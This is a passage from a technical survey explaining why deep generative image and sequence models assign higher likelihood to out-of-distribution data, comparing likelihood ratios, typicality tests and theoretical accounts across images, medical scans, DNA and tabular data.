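All the tests in the paper use color images, and the method's main weakness is with large uniform areas, which are abundant in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. Even in CIFAR-10 photographs, these areas stayed visible after the flow had turned the rest of the image into noise, and the Anderson–Darling check flagged them. The network architecture may be the cause, according to the paper. With a model trained on clothing, the method might flag digits because they have more blank space than garments, but it could also raise false alarms on garments with a lot of blank space. Ranking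 images against held-out garments would control the overall rate of false alarms, but they could still fall mostly on such garments.

### Comparing likelihoods inside a probabilistic circuit

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses another type of density model, the probabilistic circuit. It builds the distribution of a whole image from distributions of single pixels, combining them step by step through weighted sums and products. Every intermediate step, or node, is a density model for some group of pixels, so the circuit gives many likelihoods for each image.

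The method averages the likelihood at each selected node over a batch of test images. It compares these averages with the values expected under the trained circuit, which one can calculate exactly without any held-out data. The distance between the two lists of numbers is the test score:

$$\hat{d} = \lVert \mu_P - \hat{\mu}_Q \rVert_2,$$

where $\mu_P$ contains the expected values and $\hat{\mu}_Q$ the averages for the batch. If a border pixel is black in every image of both kinds, its node has a likelihood near 1 in both lists and adds almost nothing to the distance. Nodes that cover the object can then make a difference without first having to outweigh the border.

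The paper tests this on MNIST reduced to pure black and white, with one digit class as the training data and another as the outliers. It has no results for clothes against digits. The table gives the share of outlier batches detected at a resolution of 7 by 7 pixels. The thresholds are meant to allow 5% false alarms.

| Images per batch | Distance between node likelihoods | Likelihood | Typicality |
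|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.419 | 0.498 | 0.624 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.905 | 0.944 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.977 | 0.980 |

This method tests images in batches, and on single images it did worse than the circuit's plain likelihood. The paper mentions Membership Circuits, a related method from the same year that tests one input at a time.

Very large batches cause a different problem. With 1,000 genuine images of the training digit per batch, the method raised false alarms on 17.8% of batches at 7 by 7 pixels and on 82.3% at the full 28 by 28, compared with an intended 5%. The test takes its expected values from the circuit rather than from real digits, and the circuit models full-size images less accurately. With enough images in a batch, the test detects the circuit's errors and flags genuine images of the training digit as outliers.

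## Does the problem go beyond small grayscale images?

In MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the background is easy to define because it is black. Ren and colleagues also tested their likelihood ratio on color photographs and bacterial DNA, which have no equivalent of a black background. The table compares the average AUROCs for these data with those for clothes and digits.

| Score | Clothes vs. digits | Photographs vs. house numbers | Known vs. new bacteria |
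|---|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.089 | 0.095 | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio, $\mu$ tuned | 0.973 | 0.931 | 0.732 |
| Likelihood ratio, $\mu$ and $\lambda$ tuned | 0.994 | 0.930 | 0.755 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.942 | 0.728 | 0.525 |
| Ensemble of 20 classifiers | 0.857 | 0.946 | 0.695 |

### Color photographs

The reversal is almost as complete for color images as for clothes and digits. Ren and colleagues trained a PixelCNN++ on CIFAR-10 photographs. The model needed 3.20 bits per dimension for CIFAR-10 and 2.15 for SVHN house numbers. Each image has 3,072 values, so an SVHN image takes about 3,226 fewer bits than a CIFAR-10 image.

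In these images, the nearest equivalent to a background of one pixel value is a smooth region, such as clear sky or a painted wall, where each pixel nearly repeats the ones before it. But the strokes of a house number are often as smooth as the wall behind them, so the object can also be easy to predict. Dividing pixels into background and semantic then no longer separates the easy ones from the hard ones.

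Ren and colleagues' heat maps of photographs show high likelihoods in plain backgrounds. However, they picked the photographs with the highest likelihoods for this figure, whereas they chose the garments and digits at random. The maps therefore show that a plain background can raise a photograph's likelihood, but we can't use them to measure how much of the likelihood gap between photographs and house numbers comes from smooth regions.

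Kim and Yoon provide better evidence. When they added faint noise only to the house numbers, the reversal disappeared. Such noise mainly makes neighboring pixels match less closely, so the background explanation seems to hold for color images if it is about how easily pixels can be predicted from their neighbors, but not if it is about blank pixels.

The likelihood ratio doesn't require black pixels either. Suppose again that the background model differs from the main model only in allowing for noise. At a perturbation rate of 0.1, which worked best in most of Ren and colleagues' color runs, a value that takes 2.15 bits under the main model adds 0.149 bits to the ratio, and one that takes 3.20 bits adds 0.146. If every value took the average number of bits for its dataset, the house numbers' advantage would shrink from 3,226 bits to about 9.

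The ratio's lead over other methods is smaller on photographs than on clothes. Ensembles of classifiers did slightly better than the ratio, but they need labels, and the difference is well within the variation between runs. The L2 penalty, which had helped on clothes, made no difference. Ren and colleagues tuned both settings on grayscale versions of CIFAR-10 photographs, so the stand-in outliers again differed from those in the final test.

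### Bacterial DNA

Ren and colleagues originally developed the ratio to recognize DNA from unfamiliar bacteria. A classifier that identifies bacteria from DNA in blood samples, for instance, will be given DNA from species that were unknown when its developers trained it, and it may misidentify them with high confidence.

They built a dataset that imitates this by splitting bacteria according to when scientists discovered them:

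- The training data come from 10 genera discovered before 2011, including *Escherichia* and *Salmonella*.
- The outliers for tuning come from 60 genera discovered between 2011 and 2016.
- The outliers for the final test come from another 60 genera, discovered after 2016.

The in-distribution test sequences come from the 10 old genera, but from genomes released after 2016, so the test doesn't reuse training genomes. Ren and colleagues cut all the genomes into fragments of 250 letters, a length that sequencing machines commonly produce, and randomly chose 100,000 fragments per genus.

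The density model was an LSTM, a neural network that processes a sequence one step at a time and retains information from earlier steps. It assigned a probability to each of the four DNA letters, A, C, G and T, at every position. It predicted the next letter correctly 45% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

The model's likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the percentage of letters in a fragment that are G or C. GC-content ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria. Related bacteria tend to have similar values, but bacteria that differ in other ways can too, so GC-content is a poor way to tell whether a genus is new.

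A toy model shows how letter frequencies can mislead. Suppose the model ignores context and 60% of the letters in its training data are G or C. It gives G and C a probability of 0.3 each, and A and T 0.2 each. A typical training fragment then takes 493 bits, while a fragment with a GC-content of 70% takes 478 and one with 40% takes 522. The 70% fragment scores better than the typical training fragment, whatever genus it comes from.

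A background model trained on the same data, but with a fifth of the letters replaced by random ones, would give G and C a probability of 0.29 each, and A and T 0.21 each. The likelihood ratio would then be about +3 bits for the 70% fragment and −6 bits for the 40% fragment, which shrinks the gap between them from 44 bits to 9. Ren and colleagues found the same kind of change in their real models, where the ratio was roughly independent of GC-content.

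The AUROC rose from 0.626 with plain likelihood to 0.755 with the ratio. That was the best result among the methods compared, but the ratio still misranks about one in four pairs of an inlier and an outlier. The task is hard partly because new genera can be close relatives of known ones. The ratio's AUROC for a new genus had a correlation of 0.57 with the genetic distance between that genus and the nearest training genus.

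In the DNA experiment, likelihood was a weak detector, but it did not rank the groups in reverse. One reason may be that DNA has nothing like a blank area. Predicting a black pixel well saves almost 8 bits over uniform guessing, while predicting a DNA letter well saves at most 2, and this LSTM got more than half of the letters wrong. GC-content is also spread throughout the sequence, so cropping can't remove it as it can remove the margins of a digit. The experiment supports the general claim that common statistics can hide the informative ones, but it provides less evidence about blank backgrounds.

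### X-rays and CT scans

Medical scans are closer to the MNIST case because many show a body part against a black background. In *A versatile anomaly detection method for medical images*, Shibata, Hanaoka and colleagues (2020) trained one Glow model on normal chest X-rays and another on normal three-dimensional CT scans of the brain. They then tested whether each model assigned lower likelihood to images with signs of disease.

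It was higher. The AUROC was below 0.5 for every kind of abnormality they tested, in both types of scan.

In the chest X-rays, images with more zero-valued pixels tended to have higher likelihoods. X-rays of children were particularly likely to score as normal, and Shibata and colleagues think this is mainly because a child's smaller body leaves more of the image black. They compare the result to Ren and colleagues' finding on clothes and digits.

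The black surround distorts the scores, but it may not explain why diseased lungs score better than healthy ones. Body size affects the amount of black whether or not the patient is ill. For the surround to cause the reversal, the abnormal X-rays would have to contain more black on average, for example because hospitals position very ill patients differently. The reversal could also occur because cloudy patches hide the fine pattern of blood vessels and make the lungs look smoother. Shibata and colleagues didn't separate these effects.

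They describe the link with zero pixels only for the X-rays, although the CT scans had plenty of uniform area too. To save memory, they reduced each CT value to one of 128 levels:

$$I_{\text{new}} = \min(\max(I_{\text{old}} + 14,\ 0),\ 127).$$

On the standard CT scale, water is 0 and air is about −1,000, so all the air around the head becomes exactly 0. Most of the skull becomes exactly 127, the top of the range. This keeps the contrast within the brain but also creates large areas that a density model can predict almost perfectly.

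Shibata and colleagues corrected the scores with a second Glow model, trained on an unlabeled mixture of normal and abnormal scans. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\log p(\text{normal} \mid x) = \log p(x \mid \text{normal}) - \log p(x) + \text{constant},$$

where the first term comes from the model of normal scans and the second from the model of the mixture. This is a likelihood ratio whose background model has learned from real scans instead of noisy copies, so the black surround should mostly cancel.

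The corrected score had an AUROC of 0.783 for all abnormal X-rays and 0.868 for those with signs of pneumonia. It no longer appeared to correlate with the number of zero pixels, and children's X-rays no longer scored as especially normal. For the brain scans, the AUROC was 0.866, though the test set had only 33 normal and 33 abnormal scans.

About half of the scans in each mixture were abnormal, so the second model was trained on many examples of disease. Shibata and colleagues expect the method to work for unfamiliar diseases too, but it might miss a disease that is absent from the mixture. Both models could assign equally low likelihoods to scans showing that disease, which would leave the ratio near its usual value. Similar measurements seem to be missing for MRI, where the head is also surrounded by black background.

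### The most likely images under diffusion models

The density models in most of these experiments date from 2016 to 2018. Newer image generators are mostly diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and create new ones from pure noise. They produce far more realistic pictures than PixelCNN++ or Glow, so they might also assign likelihood more sensibly.

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, searched for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest density. They ran the usual random generation process down to a chosen noise level, then switched to an equation that steers the image towards the most probable result, though it finds the exact peak only if the data are Gaussian. When they switched with a lot of noise left, the results were blank images. With a moderate amount left, the results looked like cartoons, although the training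 data contained none, and with little left they were blurry photographs.

On CIFAR-10, they compared these images with 512 ordinary completions at each of several noise levels, and none of the ordinary completions had a higher likelihood. A diffusion model can therefore generate realistic photographs while assigning a higher density to unrealistic images that it almost never generates, just as the biased coin almost never lands heads 100 times in a row.

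Karczewski and colleagues also blurred photographs of faces from the FFHQ dataset. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. They measured the amount of information in each image by the size of its PNG file. Across 1,344 images (192 photographs at each of seven blur strengths, including none), images with less information had higher likelihoods, with a correlation of 97%. Blurring both shrinks the file and raises the likelihood, so the correlation is probably weaker among unaltered photographs.

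Calculating a likelihood with an ordinary diffusion model is slow, because it requires adding up small changes over many noise levels. Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, trained a network to output the likelihood directly. For a noisy image $y$, made by adding noise of variance $t$ to a clean image $x$ with $d$ pixels, the network estimates the energy $U(y,t) = -\log p(y \mid t)$. Training matches two of its derivatives to known formulas:

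$$\nabla_y U = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{y-x}{t} \,\middle|\, y\right], \qquad \frac{\partial U}{\partial t} = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{d}{2t} - \frac{\lVert y-x\rVert^2}{2t^2} \,\middle|\, y\right].$$

The first formula is the usual training target of a diffusion model and describes how the density changes when the image changes slightly. On its own, it can give the wrong relative likelihood for two very different kinds of image, such as a blank one and a textured one, because there are hardly any training images in between to connect them. The second formula connects them through noise, since all images become alike once they are noisy enough. At the highest noise level the distribution is almost exactly Gaussian, which fixes the remaining constant.

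Guth and colleagues trained the network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. The network can score 50,000 images in 12 seconds, while an ordinary diffusion network would take more than three hours.

Flat backgrounds still score highest. Among 50,000 grayscale test photographs, those with the highest likelihoods showed small objects on blank backgrounds, which were often white. Those with the lowest were full of dense texture. The log-likelihoods spanned a range of 34.4 decibels per pixel, or 11.4 bits, so the most likely photograph had about $10^{14{,}000}$ times the density of the least likely. (The range can exceed 8 bits because these are continuous densities, which can keep rising for very smooth images.)

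This is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 photographs and found that both gave nearly the same likelihood to any given image. They acknowledge that the networks could still share a bias.

The experiments also suggest that the background does not always have to be black. Making a photograph brighter or darker hardly changed its likelihood, while raising its contrast lowered it. A uniform mid-gray image scored higher than any of the example photographs. By contrast, Xiao and colleagues' VAE and PixelCNN, trained on images of clothes, gave plain gray images lower likelihoods than images of clothes. The training data may explain the difference, since ImageNet photographs contain flat areas in many shades, whereas the flat areas around the clothes are nearly all black.

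The wide range of likelihoods is also a problem for the typicality test, which would have to accept everything from nearly blank scenes to dense foliage. Guth and colleagues explain that nearly blank photographs have much higher density but don't dominate the dataset, because far fewer such images are possible. They didn't test the network as an outlier detector.

Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Useful Noise*, used Guth and colleagues' model to score artificial datasets. They ranked each artificial image among real photographs by likelihood, then measured how far the ranks were from an even spread, from 0 for perfectly even to 0.5 when every image falls beyond the same end of the photographs' range. Gaussian noise scored 0.500 because the model assigned it a lower likelihood than the photographs. FractalDB, a collection of computer-drawn fractals, scored 0.426, and they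 put it in the same noise-like group. Its fractals are mostly drawn on black, so a black background apparently doesn't guarantee a high likelihood if the figure is intricate enough.

### Tables of measurements

Data in tables, such as medical test results or bank transactions, have no background. If easy local prediction causes the reversal, the reversal should be rare in such data. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, tested this on the 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard collection for anomaly detection. They trained a simple flow on half of the normal rows in each dataset, then used its likelihood to separate the other half from the anomalies.

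The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods Kim and colleagues tried. It did worse than guessing (an AUROC below 0.5) on only one dataset, about yeast, where it scored 0.465. Eight of the other methods also did worse than guessing there, so the anomalies in that dataset seem to be hard for any method to find. Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings by its average AUROC on these same datasets, which probably makes all the scores somewhat too high but shouldn't hide a reversal.

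The first of their two explanations is that tables have fewer dimensions. Most of the datasets have under 100 columns, compared with 3,072 values in a small color image. Suppose each dimension independently gives an outlier an average advantage of 0.1 bit, with a standard deviation of 1 bit. The average total advantage then grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, but its standard deviation grows only with the square root. The AUROC would be about 0.38 with 10 dimensions, 0.16 with 100, and practically zero with 3,072.

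To test this on real images, Kim and colleagues converted the images into statistically independent components and kept only some of them. The table gives the AUROC of a flow's likelihood. House numbers are the outliers in the first three rows.

| Training data and outliers | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100, SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
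| Celebrity faces, SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |

Reducing the number of dimensions made the reversal milder, as predicted, but it also made detection worse in the direction that already worked. Even with 30 components, which is fewer than the number of columns in many tables, house numbers still got the higher likelihood more often than not. So low dimension can't fully explain why tables are different. Dropping components also removes detail from the images, so the comparison changes more than the number of dimensions.

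The second explanation fits the background account more closely. Neighboring pixels in an image are strongly related, while neighboring columns in a table, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, may be less so. Kim and colleagues measured this by estimating how many independent directions a dataset varies in and dividing by its number of columns or pixels. The ratio was 0.019 for MNIST (15 directions for 784 pixels) and 0.004 for CIFAR-10, compared with 0.417, 0.700 and 0.810 for three of the tabular datasets they list. Predicting one column from the others helps a flow much less in tabular data, so an outlier can share less with the training data by accident.

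The evidence for this is weaker within the tables. Of the 28 datasets on which the flow did not come first or second, 82% had a ratio below 0.5, but that means little without the corresponding percentage for the other 19 datasets.

A density model can take features from a trained network as input instead of pixels, which makes image data more like a table. Kim and colleagues' flow had an AUROC of 0.953 on features from CIFAR-10 and 0.946 on features from Fashion-MNIST, but only 0.584 on features from SVHN. In these ADBench tests the anomalies are other classes from the same dataset, so they don't repeat the comparison of clothes with digits. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) describes a detector for medical scans that also uses a flow trained on features from another network. A black background could still influence such features, but the likelihood would no longer include a separate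 term for each easily predicted blank pixel.

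## Would a perfect density model still be misled?

The density models in these experiments only approximate the distribution of their training images. Researchers disagree about whether an exact model of clothing would still assign higher density to digits than to clothes. Some blame errors in the trained models. If they are right, better models would fix the problem. Others think density is the wrong score for detecting outliers, however accurate the model is.

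### How much misplaced probability does it take?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, attribute the failures to the models. They think it reasonable to assume that the sources of clothing and digit images don't overlap, since nobody would expect to draw a digit from the source of Fashion-MNIST, even after infinitely many tries. A digit's true probability under the clothing source would then be zero, and a perfect clothing model would rank every garment above every digit. They acknowledge that nobody can test this assumption.

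Even a perfect density model could plausibly be misled, because the two datasets frame their images differently. A trimmed garment should reach two opposite edges of the frame, while a typical digit has black margins on all sides. An exact model of the garment images could therefore reject most digits for their margins alone. It would also reject a shirt with the same margins, so even perfect detection might have little to do with recognizing clothes.

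Clothing models don't seem to generate digits, but they can still give individual digits a high probability. Zhang and colleagues explain this by counting images. Suppose the training distribution consists of 1,000,000 equally likely images, and a model wrongly moves 1% of the probability to 10,000 outliers, spread evenly. Each outlier then has a probability of $10^{-6}$, which is higher than the $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$ of each training image, although only one generated image in 100 is an outlier. The error lowers the log-likelihood of each training image by just 0.01 nats. With 100 outliers instead of 10,000, moving 0.01% of the probability would be enough to make the outliers score higher.

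Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow scores allow a rough estimate of the misplaced share for digits, which is tiny. New digits take 989 bits on average under the model trained on digits, so MNIST behaves roughly like a set of $2^{989}$ equally likely images. The clothing model gives each of them a probability of about $2^{-1437}$. Their total probability is therefore about $2^{-448}$, or $10^{-135}$, so one would have to generate around $10^{135}$ images from the clothing model to see a digit. The estimate is crude, but it could be off by many orders of magnitude without changing the conclusion. Moving that probability back to the clothes would improve their likelihood by an amount too small to measure, so training on clothes provides practically no signal to correct it. Kim and Yoon also argue, using the entropy decomposition, that the order can flip even when a model fits its training data well.

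Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues (2024) make a similar argument about volume in *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models*. They show that all of MNIST lies in a set of simple images that fills only $10^{-116}$ of the space of possible images, so a little probability there can produce a high density. But the set is still far too large to explain the reversal, because a model that spread all its probability evenly over it would give digits about 7.5 bits per dimension, compared with 1.83 under the Glow model trained on clothes.

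Zhang and colleagues also tested whether PixelCNN++ can rank the two datasets correctly. They trained five models on clothes in the usual way, and five with an added objective that lowered the likelihood of digits. The added objective raised the AUROC on digits from 0.097 to 1.000. The average log-likelihood of clothes fell only from −1,550 to −1,562, which is about 17 bits per image if the figures are in nats. A model can therefore fit clothes almost as well without giving digits higher likelihoods. But the second five models were trained using digits, so the experiment doesn't show that training on clothes alone would ever produce such a model.

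### Objections to the typical set

According to the typicality explanation, digits can have a high density under the true clothing distribution as long as their total probability is tiny. Zhang and colleagues object that digits would then belong to the clothing distribution, so no detector could separate the two datasets perfectly. This is correct but may not matter in practice, because with an overlap of $10^{-135}$, a detector could still be right almost every time.

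They also point out that, when two distributions overlap, a worse model can be a better detector than an exact one. To show this, they treated an existing Glow model of CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and briefly trained a second Glow on 40,000 images generated by the first. The second model fit new images from the first less well, at 3.67 bits per dimension compared with 3.45 for the first model. But it was better at separating those images from celebrity faces, with an AUROC of 0.98 compared with 0.96. The result is odd but not contradictory, so it doesn't rule out the typicality explanation.

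Their last objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the typical set contains sequences of 100 flips with about 90 heads. Replacing one of these sequences with 100 heads would produce a set that is the same size and slightly more probable, but it would label an ordinary sequence as an outlier and accept 100 heads. Small size and high probability therefore can't justify preferring the typical set. Someone who suspects a two-headed coin has a good reason to flag 100 heads, but that reason comes from a second hypothesis about the coin.

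### High density with almost no probability

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, take a position between these two. They agree that digits occupy a region of high density and negligible probability, but they don't think poor fit is the cause.

Their explanation is that digits vary in fewer directions than clothes do. They illustrate it with a mixture of two Gaussian clouds in three dimensions. The main cloud has a standard deviation of 1 in two directions and $10^{-7}$ in the third. The other has a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and $10^{-7}$ in the other two, and contributes only one sample in a million. Its density at the center is still ten times the main cloud's, because its probability is concentrated in a much smaller volume.

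Kamkari and colleagues turned this into a detector that estimates the number of directions in which the model's density extends around an image. It accepts an image only if both this number and the likelihood are high. For models trained on clothes, the AUROC on digits rose from 0.073 to 0.951 with a flow and from 0.240 to 0.912 with a diffusion model. These results are somewhat optimistic because the calculation uses the best pair of thresholds for each false-alarm rate, and finding that pair requires looking at outliers.

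Their evidence against poor fit is that the flow gave digits higher likelihoods than images it had generated itself. A flow is by definition an exact model of its own output, so here the likelihood failed without any estimation error. Zhang and colleagues could reply that the flow has a tiny probability of generating a digit, while the real source of clothing images has none. The dispute then depends on whether the true probability of a digit is exactly zero or something like $10^{-135}$. An exact model could fail only if the probability is above zero, and no realistic number of clothing images could show whether it is.

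### Densities depend on how the data are encoded

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, assume an exact model. They argue that its densities are still unreliable because a density is a probability per unit of volume, so it depends on how one measures volume.

A one-dimensional example shows the problem. Suppose each input is a single brightness $x$ between 0 and 1, with density $p_X(x) = 2x$. Another camera stores the same brightness as $z = x^4$. Anyone can recover $x$ from $z$, so no information is lost. The density in the new units is

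$$p_Z(z) = p_X(x)\left|\frac{dz}{dx}\right|^{-1} = \frac{2x}{4x^3} = \frac{1}{2x^2}.$$

| Brightness $x$ | Density of $x$ | Stored value $z$ | Density of $z$ | Probability of a brightness within 0.05 of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.0016 | 12.5 | 0.04 |
| 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.4096 | 0.78 | 0.16 |

The bright input has the higher density in the first encoding and the lower density in the second. The probability of any range of brightnesses stays the same, because the change in the range's width offsets the change in density. If the camera stored $x^2$ instead, the density would be 1 everywhere, and neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test could flag anything.

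Le Lan and Dinh prove that re-encoding the inputs, even in just one dimension, can produce almost any ranking of them by density. They propose that, given unlimited data and an unlimited model, a detector's decisions should not depend on the encoding, a requirement that density does not meet.

Ordinary color conversions can also have large effects on log-density. When Dauncey and colleagues converted 20 CIFAR-10 photographs from red, green and blue values to hue, saturation and value, the log-density changed by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension, depending on the photograph. That range of 1.58 bits is larger than the gap of about 1.07 bits between photographs and house numbers that they quote from Nalisnick and colleagues.

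Re-encoding could also remove the reversal from a flow trained on clothes. Flows usually add noise that spreads each gray level over an interval of width 1. Suppose we stretched the interval for black to a width of 13 and moved all the other gray levels up by 12. The log density of each black pixel would fall by $\log_2 13 = 3.7$ bits. A digit with 243 more black pixels than a garment would lose about 899 bits relative to the garment, slightly more than its 882-bit lead under Glow. The average digit would then rank just below the average garment, although only the encoding would have changed.

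Zhang and colleagues respond that re-encoding can't turn a density of zero into a positive one, so images that can't occur in the clothing distribution would stay at the bottom of the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the data makes the density positive everywhere. The noise usually added when training flows doesn't have this effect, because it never moves a pixel beyond its own gray level.

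### Do discrete pixels avoid the problem?

PixelCNN and PixelCNN++ assign probabilities to whole-number pixel values. Relabeling a value doesn't change its probability, so the change-of-variables formula doesn't apply, as Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge. Both models still show the reversal, so the choice of coordinates can't be the general cause.

Discrete probabilities still depend on which inputs count as the same. If a scanner distinguished 13 shades of black and each background pixel took one of them at random, each shade would get one-thirteenth of the probability, and a black pixel would again take 3.7 more bits to encode. The advantage of blank backgrounds therefore depends partly on the image processing that makes so many pixels exactly zero.

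Le Lan and Dinh give an example in which an exact model disagrees with human judgment about pixels. Most pixels in their image are slightly different shades of black, and a few are white. They choose the proportions so that white has the same density as each of the many shades of black. People would call the white pixels outliers, but a density threshold accepts them and flags a rare dark gray that is hard to see. The same would happen if pixel values were whole numbers and the model assigned them probabilities instead of densities.

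### The case for a stated alternative

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the reversal isn't a paradox. A low density can show that an input is unusual for one source, but deciding which of two sources it came from requires a distribution for each.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma from hypothesis testing gives the best way to make this decision. Flagging an input $x$ adds its in-distribution probability $p_{\text{in}}(x)$ to the false-alarm rate and its probability under the alternative, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, to the detection rate. The best inputs to flag are therefore those with the highest ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, because they add the most detection per false alarm.

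Suppose there are only four possible images, and false alarms may make up 30%.

| Image | Probability as clothing | Probability under the alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1 |

A detector that flags the least likely clothing images would choose C and D and catch 30% of the outliers. Flagging only B causes as many false alarms and catches 60%, even though B is the second most likely clothing image. No other test with this false-alarm rate can catch more. Since the lemma holds at every false-alarm rate, the ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

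Plain likelihood can also be seen as a ratio whose denominator is the uniform distribution, which gives every image the same probability. Bishop proposed this in 1994. A likelihood threshold is therefore the best test for uniform noise, and it catches such noise almost perfectly. With continuous data, however, which distribution is uniform depends on the encoding. A ratio between two densities avoids this problem because changing the encoding multiplies both by the same factor. Le Lan and Dinh recommend density ratios for this reason.

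Ren and colleagues' background model can then serve as an alternative in which outliers look like clothes with random pixels. Serrà and colleagues' compressor can serve as one that gives higher probability to images that compress to smaller files. Zhang and Wischik conclude that the likelihood ratio is a principled method rather than a fix for a faulty score. They suggest defining an image's semantics as the features that in-distribution images have and the alternative lacks.

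However, the lemma guarantees the best result only against the stated alternative, which here is noisy images of clothes rather than digits. Ren and colleagues' classifier was built to separate clean images of clothes from noisy ones, yet it did worse than guessing on digits. The lemma therefore can't explain why the ratio between their density models worked so well. Dauncey and colleagues add that replacing pixels with uniformly random values reintroduces the dependence on encoding.

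A poor alternative can also make detection worse. Kamkari and colleagues tested likelihood ratios with their flows and got an AUROC of only 0.666 on digits. When they trained on house numbers and used CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers, the ratio reduced the AUROC from 0.987 to 0.302.

The ideal alternative for detecting digits would be a model of digits. With Nalisnick and colleagues' two Glow models, the ratio would favor the digit model by 448 bits for an average digit. But anyone with enough digits to train that model could train an ordinary classifier instead.

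Zhang and colleagues agree that one has to say which outliers matter. They prove that any score, even one from an exact model, does no better than guessing against some sources of outliers. For likelihood, one such source would include only a few of the garments at each likelihood level but keep the overall distribution of likelihoods the same.

### When a better fit makes detection worse

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) mainly criticizes detectors built on classifiers, but extends the criticism to density models. It argues that an estimate of $p(x)$ can't be used to determine whether $x$ is more likely to have come from a different distribution, and that improving the estimate can make detection worse.

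In its toy example, the training data follow a Gaussian with mean 0, and the outliers follow one with mean 2. The model is also a Gaussian, but its mean can vary. All three have standard deviation 1. The table shows the results for four values of the model's mean.

| Center of the model | Extra bits per training point | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.500 |
| 0 (exact) | 0 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.72 | 0.919 |
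| −3 | 6.49 | 0.921 |

Moving the center away from the outliers makes the model fit its training data less well but improves detection. The exact model treats points far to the left as outliers, although hardly any outliers lie there. As the center moves left, detection improves because the model's ranking approaches an ordering by $x$, which is the same ordering that the likelihood ratio between the two Gaussians gives. If the outliers were centered at −2 instead, the model centered at −1 would do no better than guessing, so moving the center helps only if one knows where the outliers are.

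The paper found similar conflicts in larger models. It fitted a mixture of Gaussians to features of ImageNet photographs, then gradually replaced the fitted covariances with a cruder one. As it did so, the likelihood of ImageNet features fell, but detection of unfamiliar classes steadily improved. Among RealNVP flows of different sizes trained on celebrity faces, the AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images first rose and then fell as the likelihood of new faces increased.

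The paper also tested a diffusion transformer, a modern image generator trained on ImageNet. The outlier score was the diffusion loss, which measures the model's error in predicting the noise in an image and approximates a bound on the image's likelihood. The model detected iNaturalist's pictures of plants and animals reasonably well but failed badly on a collection of textures. It could often remove noise from the textures accurately, although it had never trained on them.

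The transformer result is good evidence that a model that generates realistic images won't necessarily detect outliers. It is weaker evidence about blank backgrounds, because the textures fill the frame and the model works on a compressed version of each image instead of its pixels.

Even an exact model may describe the data in more detail than a detector needs. The paper gives the example of a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, an exact model gives each dog breed, on average, one-hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. Dogs would look like outliers simply because they have more breeds. The paper suggests modeling only the features that matter for the task, but which ones matter depends on what the user wants to count as an outlier.

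### What would better clothing models do?

If Zhang and colleagues are right, the reversal should disappear once a clothing model gives practically no probability to images that can't be clothes. Improving the model's likelihoods on new garments wouldn't be enough, because the misplaced probability is already too small to affect them. The model would need a different training objective or architecture. This fits Schirrmeister and colleagues' finding that a fully connected Glow modeled clothes worse than the ordinary version but detected digits better.

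Le Lan and Dinh's argument gives no reason to expect outlier detection to get steadily better or worse as density models improve. A better flow would still rank images differently under different encodings, and their theorem gives no prediction about digits for discrete models such as PixelCNN++. If Kamkari and colleagues are right, the reversal can persist in very good models, but a detector that also measures how many directions the density extends in should still work.

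In Zhang and Wischik's view, a better clothing model improves only one half of the ratio. It should help detect digits if the alternative resembles digits, but it can't make up for an unsuitable alternative. The 2025 paper makes the least optimistic prediction, that improving a clothing model could make it either better or worse at detecting digits.

Kamkari and colleagues report plain-likelihood results for a flow and for a diffusion model, which is a newer type of model. Their diffusion model of clothes still ranked most digits above clothes, but the reversal was milder than the flow's. On Omniglot's handwritten characters, the reversal disappeared, with an AUROC of 0.952 for the diffusion model compared with 0.085 for the flow. The two models used different image sizes and preprocessing, so the change may not be due to a better fit.
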